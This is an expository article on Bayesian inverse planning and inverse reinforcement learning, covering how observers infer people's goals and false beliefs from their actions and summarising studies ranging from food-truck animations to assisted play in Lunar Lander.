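Here s is the state she is in, a is the action and g is the goal. The expression exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sum runs over every action a′ she could take, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β (beta) sets how closely her choices follow the values. If β is 1, a woman who wants the café steps left with probability 0.88 and right with probability 0.12.

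Suppose she takes one step left and then two steps right. To get the likelihood of the whole path, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the steps:

- if she wants the café, 0.88 × 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 0.0125
- if she wants the library, 0.12 × 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 0.0925

Finally, Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the prior:

P(g | a₁, …, aₙ) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

The priors are equal, so the probability of the library is 0.0925 divided by the sum of the two likelihoods, or about 88 per cent. Each step left multiplies the odds in favour of the café by e², about 7.4, and each step right divides them by the same factor. The step left cancels one of the steps right, so despite the slip, the observer is as sure of the library as after a single step towards it.

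### What beta does

When β is zero, every action is equally likely whatever the person wants, so the posterior equals the prior. As β approaches infinity, the probability of the best action approaches one. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls β the "rationality constant" for this reason. A perfectly rational person would never take the woman's three-step path to either goal, so an observer who assumed an infinite β would give her steps zero likelihood under both goals and could not interpret them.

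| β | Chance of stepping towards the goal | Odds for the café after five steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 148 to 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 22,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 485 million to 1 |

The formula also makes serious errors rarer than minor ones. If a wrong step set the woman back twice as far, she would take it about 2 per cent of the time instead of 12. This is more realistic than a fixed error rate for someone who takes more care when more is at stake. Because serious errors are rarer, the observer treats an apparent one as strong evidence of a different goal.

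Researchers have offered several reasons for using this formula. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), one is that it gives the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes the least beyond certain constraints taken from observed behaviour. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives another reason, based on a person who starts out indifferent between actions and has limited energy to find out which is best. That person does best by following a Boltzmann rule in which β stands for the energy available.

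The formula's predictions also depend partly on how the modeller divides up the possible actions, even when the division should make no difference. The same paper connects this problem with work by Debreu in 1960. Suppose the corridor has two identical lanes leading left. If the observer counts them as separate actions, the chance that a woman who wants the library goes left rises from 12 to 21 per cent, although nothing about her has changed.

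### When the same error repeats

Now suppose she wants the library but walks left because she believes a shortcut that way is open, when it is actually closed. After she takes five steps, the observer puts the odds at about 22,000 to 1 in favor of her wanting the café.

Under this model, a woman who wants the library can take five steps left only by slipping five separate times, and the chance of that is about 1 in 42,000. But her only error was believing that the library was to the left. The observer counted that error five times, even though every step left was sensible given her belief and the later steps added no evidence that she wanted the café.

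Assuming a lower β does not solve this. With a β of 0.1, five steps left would give odds of only 2.7 to 1 for the café, but one step left and two right would give the library a probability of only 55 per cent. The observer would no longer be confidently wrong, but would learn very little from anyone's actions.

The observer does better by including the false belief among the possible explanations, as models that infer beliefs and goals together do. If the observer thinks that one in 50 people who want the library would believe there is a way round, the odds in favour of the café level off at about 50 to 1, however far left she goes. The observer still wrongly favours the café, but the error is easier to correct. If she finds the way closed and turns back, the odds become roughly even after two steps to the right, compared with five in the basic model.

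Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give a similar example. A person can walk to work by three routes and takes a longer one four days running. If the observer knows that the person just wants to get to the office, the standard model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day, because earlier choices do not affect its predictions once the goal is known. If the observer does not know the goal, the model can revise only its estimate of the goal, so it will treat a habit as a preference for the longer route.

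Their alternative applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of separate actions. In this model, a person is more likely to have a good policy than a bad one but tends to keep the one they have, so an observer who has seen the longer route four times expects it again. They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. On all three kitchen layouts, the standard Boltzmann model predicted players' moves no better than random guessing. The policy version did nearly as well as a model trained on many recordings of other players, although it adapted to each player within a single game of under three minutes. The researchers knew what the players were trying to do, so they were testing prediction, not goal inference. They argue that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the goal is known is unlikely to recover the goal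 from behaviour.

A more flexible reward function does not necessarily help either. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice. They fitted a standard inverse reinforcement learning model to 100 of the driver's journeys, adjusting the noise, how much the driver valued future rewards, and a bonus for driving on ice between traffic cones. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often. The fitted driver crossed one, largely avoided the other, and sometimes failed to reach the destination. Banerjee and colleagues chose this road layout to show that the failure can happen, so the result does not indicate how common it is.

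Besides inattention, *Human irrationality* models people who are too optimistic, too averse to losses or too focused on immediate rewards. Each of these biases pushes choices in a consistent direction. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* concludes that random noise cannot explain all the ways people fall short of the best action.

### Comparing the model with people

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people's judgements resemble this calculation. Sixteen participants watched films of a dot moving across a 17-by-9 grid containing a wall and three goals marked with letters. The researchers told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each film stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers made 99 different displays by moving one of the goals, changing the dot's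 path, and opening or closing a gap in the wall.

Two of the goals were on the far side of the wall, one at the top and one at the bottom. When the wall was solid, a dot travelling round it could have been heading for either. When the wall had a gap, a dot heading for the bottom goal should have gone through the gap, and participants rated that goal as less likely if the dot went round the wall. They were comparing what the dot did with what it could have done, as infants seem to do in rational imitation.

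The researchers compared four models. In the first, the dot has a single fixed goal. In the second, the goal can change along the way. In the third, the dot can detour to one subgoal before the final goal. The fourth is a simple rule of thumb that uses only the latest move and treats whatever the dot has just moved towards as its goal.

Two further experiments used different questions. In one, another 16 participants saw a longer path and judged what the dot had been aiming for at an earlier point along it. In the other, 23 participants watched up to four complete journeys and predicted which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting point. The table shows how closely each model's answers correlated with people's, where 1 is a perfect match.

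| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | –0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal allowed | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment because their predictions usually match. They differ when the latest move is ambiguous. In some displays, the dot had gone round a wall with a gap in it and was now equally close to the best routes to the top and bottom goals. Participants rated the top goal nearly twice as likely as the bottom one, so they had considered the earlier detour. The rule of thumb gave the two goals about the same rating. These few displays are better evidence for inverse planning than the overall correlations are.

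The model with one fixed goal did worst because it can explain a change of direction only as noise. In the first experiment, it matched people best with a β of 0.5, whereas the model with changing goals did best with a β of 2. A low β may therefore mean that the person is erratic or that the model lacks the right explanation for their actions.

The third experiment shows how people separate chance from purpose. They tended to ignore small deviations from the direct route, but when the dot made a large detour, or passed through the same spot from several starting points, they inferred that it meant to go there. The subgoal model behaves similarly, because a subgoal has a lower prior probability than a direct journey but makes a repeated detour much more probable. The inference is reasonable in these mazes. Elsewhere, someone might make the same detour every day because of a false belief about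 the direct route, and these models cannot represent that because they assume the dot knows the whole maze.

No single model best matched people's answers in all three experiments, which could mean that the researchers tried enough models that one would fit any result. So they calculated how well each model explained the movements on the screen, without using people's answers. In each experiment, the model that explained the movements best also matched people's answers best. Participants may have adjusted their idea of what a goal could be to suit what they were watching, though the evidence for this is only three matches.

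The experiments also provide little evidence about inferring goals from failure, because every move took the dot to its intended position, with no slips or unlucky results. The correlations measure how well the models' inferences match people's judgments, but they don't show whether either would be right about what a real person wants.

### Bodies, obstacles and other people

More recent studies keep the Bayesian calculation but give the observer a more complete model of how much effort actions take and what they can achieve. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) showed 60 people someone's first move with a set of building blocks and asked which of two finished arrangements the builder wanted. In other trials, they showed the arrangement and asked about the move. Sometimes the quickest way to build an arrangement is to pull out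 one block and let those resting on it fall into place. A model without gravity misses this shortcut, so it can rate an efficient move as a poor one.

Their model simulates gravity and a simplified body, and its answers correlated with people's at 0.88, significantly better than those of a version without the physics. It still uses a Boltzmann formula, but applies it to whole plans, so that plans whose movements take less energy are more probable. It also randomly varies where the hands put the blocks. This separates faulty execution from poor choices, which the basic model treats as the same kind of noise.

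*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with animations of two shapes that push objects around and help or hinder each other. A shape may be too weak to move an object or too large to fit through an opening, so an observer has to consider what it can do as well as what it wants. The model infers strength, goals and relationships together by simulating the scene under different assumptions and comparing the results with the animation. Its judgements about goals correlated with people's at 0.82, compared with less than 0.6 for the alternatives, including inverse planning without physics. Even when the two shapes had unrelated goals, the version without physics identified only 35 per cent of the goals correctly.

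When the two shapes were trying to move the same object to different places, the full model still identified only 59 per cent of goals, compared with 76 per cent for people. It often inferred that one shape was only trying to obstruct the other. Ying and colleagues point out that once two shapes are pushing against each other, their movement no longer shows where either is trying to go. The best evidence of their goals is therefore what they did before they touched.

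Some attempts fail because the goal is impossible, and many planning programs discard impossible goals from the start. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) gives the example of a guard watching someone approach a locked conference room with a lounge outside it. If the person stops at the door for a long time, the guard may infer that they wanted to go in, but a program that had already ruled out the conference room could not make that inference.

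Zhang and colleagues studied this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to set positions. People who had seen no moves slightly favoured achievable goals, choosing them 61 per cent of the time when the other goal was impossible. Once they had seen some moves, whether a goal was achievable mattered very little. They relied mainly on the moves and, to a lesser extent, on how long the player paused. Pauses are informative because harder goals take more thought. When the participants played the puzzles themselves, they spent an average of 7.75 seconds on the key move towards a hard goal and 2.84 seconds on the key move towards an easy one. The basic model ignores time, so it treats a quick error and a considered choice as the same evidence.

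Other people can also make an action less appealing. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, ask what an observer should conclude when two people take bites from the same burrito. Close friends may do this without hesitation. If colleagues who barely know each other do it, they probably want the burrito badly or have no easy way to get a knife. If sharing would have been awkward, walking away is weaker evidence that they don't want the food. An observer who considers only food and effort will mistake their restraint for lack of interest.

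The researchers added a penalty for discomfort, which is larger the more an action exposes people to each other and smaller the closer they are. Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, people read short stories and judged how much a pair wanted something, how close they were, or how much effort another option would have taken. The model's predictions correlated with average judgements at about 0.99. Standard inverse planning gave almost the same answers whatever the relationship. The correlation is so high partly because averaging over many people and stories removes most of the disagreement between them. The stories about food were set in the United States, and people elsewhere may find sharing more or less uncomfortable.

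People also act on these inferences, for example when deciding how long to watch someone. In the treasure hunt in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, players could pay a small cost to watch another character who knew where a useful object was, or pay more to search for themselves. A model that inferred the character's goal and weighed these costs predicted how long people watched, with a correlation of 0.83. People tended to watch longer than the model predicted, often by a step or two. The researchers suggest people were allowing for the chance that the character's last move was a mistake, though people may simply have been cautious.

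*Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) extended this approach to four experiments. The full model again matched people closely, scoring 0.89 on a concordance measure that also penalises predictions that are consistently too high or too low. Models that left out goal inference, the weighing of costs or both scored no higher than 0.21. In one experiment, a novice did not yet know where things were, so players had to infer both what the novice wanted and how the novice's beliefs changed along the way.

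## Learning what a person wrongly believes about the world

To understand the woman who walks left because she believes there is a shortcut, an observer has to infer her beliefs together with her goal. The observer then has to compare more combinations of beliefs and goals, and different combinations often predict the same action.

In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) give the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library one Sunday morning and finds it locked. He probably wants a book and falsely believes that the library opens on Sundays. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book badly enough to try anyway. That would be the more likely explanation if he came at midnight on a Saturday. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and only want to use the night drop box.

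### The lunch truck that wasn't there

To study how people handle this ambiguity, Baker and colleagues made animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. As the student leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean food.

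People who watch this conclude that he likes Mexican food best and thought the Mexican truck was behind the building. There was no Mexican truck on campus that day, so an observer who considered only the things he walked towards would never work out his goal.

The model extends inverse planning by giving the student a belief, which is a probability for each thing that might be in the far spot, as well as a score for each truck and a small penalty for each step. He can see only what is in his line of sight, and he updates his belief when the far spot comes into view. This is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a series of decisions by someone who cannot see the whole state of the world. The observer works out how the student would probably act under each combination of beliefs and scores, again using the Boltzmann formula, and then applies Bayes' rule to the path he took.

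A simplified version shows how beliefs and desires trade off. Suppose that Mexican food is worth m to the student and Korean food k, that he thinks the Mexican truck is behind the building with probability p, and that going to look costs him c. If the truck isn't there, he can still eat Korean food, so it is worth looking when

p × (m − k) > c

If c is 2, he will look if he is 80 per cent sure and prefers Mexican food by 3 points, since 0.8 × 3 is 2.4. He will also look if he is only 15 per cent sure but prefers it by 20 points. His walk shows that the product of his confidence and his preference is large enough, but not which of the two is large. A longer walk raises c, so it suggests a stronger belief, a stronger desire or both. Participants' ratings changed with the length of the walk as the full model predicts.

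Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what, before setting out, he had expected to find in the far spot. In the 54 animations that showed the whole journey, the model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.11 for a version of the model in which the student always knows where the trucks are, and 0.61 and 0.39 for one in which he starts with a belief but never updates it.

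Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, compared the model with more alternatives and added a second experiment. Their first experiment has the same number of participants, exclusions (one) and animations (78) as the 2011 experiment, so it appears to be a new analysis of the same data, not a replication. The table gives the correlations with people's answers.

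| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows where everything is | 0.72 | –0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The last model uses the student's movement towards or away from each spot, with weights fitted to people's answers, and does not represent a mind. It predicted people's ratings of his beliefs as well as the full model did, so those ratings are weak evidence that people reason about beliefs the way the full model does. However, the movement model did worse on desires, and its belief predictions mostly fell into two clusters, so it missed finer differences between the animations.

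The second experiment is more convincing. The researchers told 176 people that a student preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, but didn't show them which of the three carts stood where. People had to work that out from his path, and either of his two favourites might be closed. In one case, he could see the north cart from the start, walked until he could see the west one, then went back and ate at the north cart. Participants overwhelmingly judged that the north cart was Burmese and the west one Afghani. This would explain his path, since he would have passed up Burmese food to look for Afghani, found that cart closed and returned. Even with 48 fitted weights, the movement cues matched people's judgments much less closely than the full model did.

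Both experiments test how people interpret an on-screen figure that has no real beliefs, so they cannot show that people would interpret a real student correctly. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate how rationally others act.

The model also matched people's judgements about desires more closely than their judgements about beliefs. The 2011 paper suggests this is because reaching for a glass shows that someone wants it, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it. The more recent *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* uses joint inference about goals, beliefs and plans to explain how people understand statements about what someone else thinks.

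### Ignorance and temptation

People can also fail to get what they want because they change their minds on the way. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking well and still be wrong about what they value. Evans and his colleagues built a model that allows for both false beliefs and temptation, and tested it with a map of places to eat.

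Alice sets off on the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. This makes little sense whichever she prefers. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted doughnuts, another branch was closer to where she started.

Evans and colleagues explain her behaviour with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how strongly the person discounts. With k equal to 1 and the delay in days, someone would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30. After 30 days, they would change their mind and take the $100.

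In the model, each place to eat has one value on arrival and another a step later. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doughnut is worth 10 at first and –4 a step later, and the café is worth 4 and then 10. The nearer doughnut shop is three steps from the start and the café is six. The doughnut shop Alice passes is two steps before the café.

| Where Alice is | Discounted value of a doughnut | Discounted value of the café |
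|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| At the door of the second doughnut shop | 8.0 | 3.8 |

Without discounting, the café is worth 14 and a doughnut 6. Alice heads for the café because she slightly prefers it from a distance, then gives in when a doughnut is immediately available. Evans and colleagues call her *Naive* because she assumes that her preference won't change along the way. Beth has similar tastes but is *Sophisticated*, so she predicts that she would give in and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

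The model infers what someone wants by comparing combinations of five unknowns: the person's beliefs about which places are open, how much they value each place, whether they are Naive, Sophisticated or neither, how strongly they discount, and how noisy their choices are. Under this model, Alice's path implies that she is either Naive or very erratic. If she is Naive, she must prefer the café to doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not strongly enough to resist the doughnuts.

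Beth's longer route also passes a noodle shop. If the shop is closed and the observer doesn't know whether Beth knew that, she may have gone there for noodles and settled for the café. Either temptation or a false belief that the shop was open could then explain her walk.

The researchers compared the model with people in three experiments. In the first, 120 people learned that the person on the map knew all about the restaurants, and saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this background. They more often mentioned a false belief, such as not knowing about the closer doughnut shop, or a simple preference, such as liking one branch better. The model's three leading explanations for each path matched theirs.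 It rates temptation lower here because temptation produces these paths only if the values are in a narrow range, as they are in the table.

In the third experiment, participants saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once, by the longer route. The model gave a probability of 59 per cent that this person preferred the café, whereas a model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of the 50 participants, 27 (54 per cent) judged that the person preferred the café. A split this close could easily happen by chance, so it does not show that people in general would infer a preference for the café, but it does suggest that many participants were not simply counting visits.

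Evans and colleagues judge the model by whether it agrees with people, assuming that people are good at interpreting everyday choices. They say that finding a better standard is a priority for further work, since people may share wrong assumptions about each other.

### When actions don't do what the person expects

The student and the diners may have been wrong about where lunch was, but they knew how to walk there. People can also be wrong about the dynamics, meaning what their actions will do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) start from the observation that an action can be bad in the real world but nearly the best one under the person's internal model. For example, a driver who skids on ice may have steered correctly for a dry road.

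Suppose that the woman in the corridor is now driving a small cart with two buttons. She may believe that the buttons work normally or that they are reversed. With β set to 1, as before, the chances that she presses the left button are:

| What she wants | Believes the buttons are normal | Believes they are reversed |
|---|---|---|
| To go to the café, on the left | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| To go to the library, on the right | 0.12 | 0.88 |

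If a person presses left, she may want the café and believe the buttons are normal, or want the library and believe they are reversed. The press has a probability of 0.88 under both explanations, and every later press will also be equally probable under both, so only the prior can favour one over the other.

Observing one trip with a known destination can show which explanation is more likely. If the observer asks her to drive to the café and she presses right five times, the odds that she believes the buttons are reversed increase by a factor of about 22,000. When she later presses left on a trip of her own, the observer can infer that she wants the library. This assumes she has the same belief on both trips, although watching the cart go the wrong way ought to change her mind.

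Reddy and colleagues use the same strategy for problems with far more states and possible beliefs. They first learn a person's internal model by watching the person perform training tasks with a known reward function. Then they use that model to interpret what the person does when the goal is unknown.

A program can usually learn dynamics from examples of a state, an action and the state that followed. That does not work here, because the state that followed shows how the world behaves, and the researchers need the state the person expected. They infer it from the person's choices by way of *soft Q-values*. A soft Q-value is the value of an action to a person who will go on choosing by the Boltzmann formula:

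Q(s, a) = expected value of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

R is the reward for the task, s′ is the next state, and γ sets how much later rewards count. V is the value of being in a state, and it is "soft" because it combines the values of all actions instead of taking only the highest. The expectation in the first line is over the next states that the person's internal model predicts, so a different internal model gives different Q-values and therefore different actions.

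The algorithm adjusts the Q-values and the internal model together to satisfy two requirements. The Q-values should make the person's actions probable, and they should be consistent with the first equation. If δ is the difference between the two sides of that equation, the algorithm minimises

Σ −log P(action | state) + (ρ/2) Σ δ²

The first sum is large when the Q-values make the person's actions improbable. The second is large when the Q-values are inconsistent with the internal model and the reward, and ρ sets how much this inconsistency counts. Each task has its own Q-values because its rewards are different, but all the tasks share one internal model.

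One training task is not enough to identify a person's beliefs, even when the task's reward is known. Anything the cart driver did on the way to the café could be explained by a belief that every button leads straight there. A trip to the library rules that out, since the same belief would make the library impossible to reach. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks. Instead or as well, they can assume that the person expects each action to do something that one of the available actions really does. The driver may then confuse left with right, but she cannot believe that a button teleports her.

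Once the algorithm has learned the internal model, it can be used in two ways. An observer can infer an unknown reward function by running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with the dynamics the person believes in instead of the real ones. An assistant can help with the controls by working out what the person expected each action to do, then carrying out the action whose real effect is closest to that. When the driver presses left and expects to go right, the assistant moves the cart right. It doesn't have to know where she is going or why.

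### Testing the method on simulated and real users

Reddy and colleagues first tested their algorithm on simulated users, because they could set these users' beliefs and compare them with what the algorithm inferred. In a grid of 49 squares, where any square could be the target, they gave one user a scrambled idea of which button moved in which direction. For another user, the scrambling differed from square to square. The algorithm recovered the users' beliefs more accurately with more training tasks, and did better when the scrambling was the same everywhere. Assuming that users expect only effects the buttons can really produce helped in that case, but had mixed results when the scrambling varied.

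Another simulated user had to move an object to a target. The arrow keys changed the object's acceleration, but the user believed that they set its speed and that it would stop when the keys were released. The object kept overshooting, and often circled the target or left the screen. The algorithm recovered both false beliefs, and with its assistance the user usually moved the object straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues chose this example because earlier research had found that people tend to underestimate inertia.

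A third simulation tested whether the method could recover what a user wanted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user understood the scrambled buttons, failed to learn the right rewards. It succeeded when the researchers gave it the internal model from the training tasks. Learning the rewards and the internal model at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning them separately. Reddy and colleagues connect this with a theoretical result by Armstrong and Mindermann on how difficult it is to infer both preferences and rationality from behaviour.

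The test with real people used Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Nine men and three women took part, with an average age of 24. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. The order varied between players so that practice would not favour one condition. The nine possible landing sites were the training tasks.

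The researchers could run the game's physics but not write them as a formula, so they tried 100 random versions of the game, varying settings such as engine power, and looked for the ones in which the players' actions would have made the most sense. The speed of the game mattered most. People played as if the game ran more slowly and gravity were weaker than they really were, which explains why they so often hit the ground. To assist each player, the researchers used an internal model learned from earlier players' unassisted rounds. When they checked it against the player's own rounds, they found the same model, so the players seem to have misjudged the game in a similar way.

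With assistance, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less often (p < 0.0001 for both). The table gives their average agreement with several statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
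| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The last two rows are the most informative about intentions. With the assistance, players felt much more strongly that the game had done what they meant, but not significantly more strongly that it had obeyed their key presses. They also rated their understanding of the physics higher, which is expected if the assistance made the craft behave more like the one they had imagined.

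The improvement does not prove that the learned model matches what players believed. With assistance, the craft's average speed fell by 30 per cent and players took 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which made it easier to keep the craft stable. Other assistance that slowed the craft might also have prevented crashes, but the study compared this method only with no assistance. The study also did not test whether the algorithm could infer an unknown reward from a real player. The evidence that it can comes from the simulated user on the grid.

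### What the reviewers doubted

One of the paper's three reviewers for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, asked whether poor play had to come from a false belief. A person who knows exactly how the controls work may still be unable to find the right one in time. This objection is hard to dismiss for Lunar Lander, because someone with slow reactions would also play as if the game were slower than it is. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one takes too much thought.

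Whether a player has misjudged the game's gravity or has slow fingers may not matter much for assistance, since slowing the craft helps in either case. It matters more for teaching, because explaining the gravity might help a player who has misjudged it but is unlikely to help one with slow fingers.

The same reviewer pointed out that the method cannot handle beliefs that change. Reddy and colleagues assume that a person's internal model stays the same, which they consider reasonable for people who have practised with a system and still find it unintuitive. The reviewer also asked how, outside a game, researchers would get people to pursue a reward function the researchers had chosen. Someone learning a household's preferences can't easily give its members nine training tasks and be sure that they are all pursuing only the stated goal.

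A second reviewer was uneasy about assuming that people choose nearly optimally under a model of the world that might be completely wrong, and wanted a more principled way to combine false beliefs with poor decisions. The reviewer also suggested a different Lunar Lander task, such as hovering, to test whether the method could infer what real players wanted.

The third reviewer objected to estimating beliefs separately from rewards, because people who misunderstand how something works may adjust what they aim for. A pilot who thinks the craft is hard to steer, for example, might settle for landing anywhere. The reviewer considered it unfair to compare the method only with algorithms that assume no false beliefs, and asked for a comparison with learning beliefs and rewards jointly. The published paper includes this comparison in the simulation where joint learning did much worse. That result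 shows that joint learning is difficult, but it doesn't test the reviewer's concern, because the simulated user's rewards did not depend on its beliefs.

### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

Neuroscientists cannot tell an animal what to want or ask it what it believes, so they have reason to try to learn both together. In *inverse rational control*, they assume that an animal does what is best given its own understanding of a task, then search for the internal model and rewards that together best explain its behaviour. They describe such an animal as rational but not optimal.

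Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that collects food from two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and coloured lights give unreliable hints about whether a box contains any. Travelling between boxes and pressing a button to open one both subtract from the animal's total reward. The animal knows how the task works in general but has some of the numbers wrong. For example, it thinks food comes and goes faster in the first box than it does. It believes food appears with a probability of 0.20 per time step and disappears with a probability of 0.10, but the true figures are 0.15 and 0.05.

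The researchers used 5,000 time steps to estimate what the animal believed about the food, how much effort each action took, and how confident it was at each moment that a box contained food. The estimates were close to the true values, but they overstated how often the animal expected food to appear and understated how often it expected food to disappear. These errors should have made a simulated animal open the boxes more, but the estimates also overstated the effort of pressing the button, which compensated. An animal simulated with the estimated values therefore behaved much like the original. An observer could mistake an animal that is pessimistic about finding food for one that finds opening boxes tiresome.

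Wu and colleagues assume that the experimenter sees everything the animal sees. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, drop that assumption and allow smooth movement. In their task, a "firefly" flashes on the ground and the animal has to steer to where it was. There are no landmarks, so the animal must use the apparent motion of the ground to judge how far it has travelled. If it misjudges its speed, it will stop in the wrong place even if it remembers where the firefly was.

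Calculating the best behaviour for every possible set of beliefs and rewards would take too long, so the researchers trained a neural network that takes the beliefs and rewards as input and learns to act well across the whole range. They then searched for the beliefs and rewards that made the network's behaviour best match that of the animal they were studying, averaging over what the animal might have perceived. The method closely recovered the beliefs and rewards of simulated animals.

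These results are more encouraging about joint learning than those of Reddy and colleagues, but they come from an easier problem. The researchers described each animal with a limited set of numbers and generated its behaviour with the same kind of model they used to interpret it. A real animal may misunderstand the task in a way these numbers can't express. *Inverse Rational Control* suggests extending the set to include superstitions, such as a belief that the two boxes fill up together, but the researcher still has to think of the superstition first. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) adds brain activity as evidence and likewise tests the approach on simulated animals.

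Golub and colleagues had earlier estimated the internal models of rhesus monkeys that controlled a device through a brain–computer interface. Their method uses a known reward function, so it doesn't have to infer the reward function and the internal model together. It also assumes that the monkeys' errors come partly from delayed sensory feedback, which leaves them with an out-of-date idea of where the device is.

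In education, too, the observer usually knows the goal. Anna Rafferty, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues used inverse planning to infer students' misconceptions from their actions in settings such as educational games, and then to choose hints and feedback. Suppose a student turns 3(x + 2) = 12 into 3x + 2 = 12. The student is trying to solve for x, so the mistake may come from carelessness or a false belief about brackets, but it is not evidence of a different goal.

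Suppose one student in ten has this misconception, that those students make the error 90 per cent of the time, and that the others make it 5 per cent of the time. The probability that a student has the misconception is 67 per cent after one such error and 97 per cent after two. A tutor might reasonably ask the student to check the work after the first error and explain brackets after the second.

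Reddy and colleagues point out that Rafferty's method chooses from a fixed list of possible misconceptions, whereas theirs can also adjust continuous quantities such as the strength of gravity. The difference is smaller in practice, because they also used a list for Lunar Lander, with 100 versions of the physics, and they say that internal models with many more adjustable numbers would need stronger constraints than the ones they tried. A list also helps with teaching, because someone can write a useful hint for each misconception in advance.

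### Telling a false belief from an unusual goal

The most direct way to separate beliefs from desires is to study actions whose goal is already known, as in the training tasks and the algebra lesson. In the second food-cart experiment, too, participants knew the student's preferences and could use his path to work out what he had seen. But this only works if the observer is right about the goal. If a Lunar Lander player wants to crash, the algorithm will still assume the player was trying to land and look for mistaken beliefs about the physics that would explain the player's actions.

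When the observer can't fix the person's goal, it helps to watch the person in different settings, especially settings where the possible beliefs and desires would lead to different actions. If Harold goes to the library every Sunday, he may wrongly believe that it is open, or he may want to use the drop box. Watching him make the same trip another twenty times would add very little. But if the library moves the drop box to the other side of campus, he would still walk to the library in the first case and would walk to the box's new location in the second.

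Harold's reaction to the locked door is also informative. If he wanted a book and thought the library was open, he should look surprised, go home and choose another day next time. If he only wanted to return a book, he has no reason to do any of this. The food-truck model uses this kind of evidence, drawing much of what it infers from the student turning back when he sees the Lebanese truck. Reddy's algorithm cannot use such evidence, because it assumes that experience does not change the person's internal model.

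Assuming that a person's beliefs stay fixed is a more serious limitation when false beliefs are short-lived. Players in the puzzle games studied by Liu, Warrier and colleagues corrected most of their firmly held false conclusions before the game ended. An algorithm that assumed a fixed belief would have averaged over the time before and after each correction, and its estimate would have matched the player's beliefs at neither time. In Lunar Lander, however, players still misjudged the craft after practice, perhaps because a crash shows that something went wrong but not what.

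A model can include changing beliefs if it also specifies how people learn. The 2026 study *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* did this for a novice who gradually discovered where objects were. The novice learns an object's location by seeing it, so their next belief is fairly easy to predict. It is harder to predict what someone will conclude from a crash, since one player may decide that gravity is stronger than it seemed and another that the left thruster is broken.

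## Inferring goals from people who plan only part of the way

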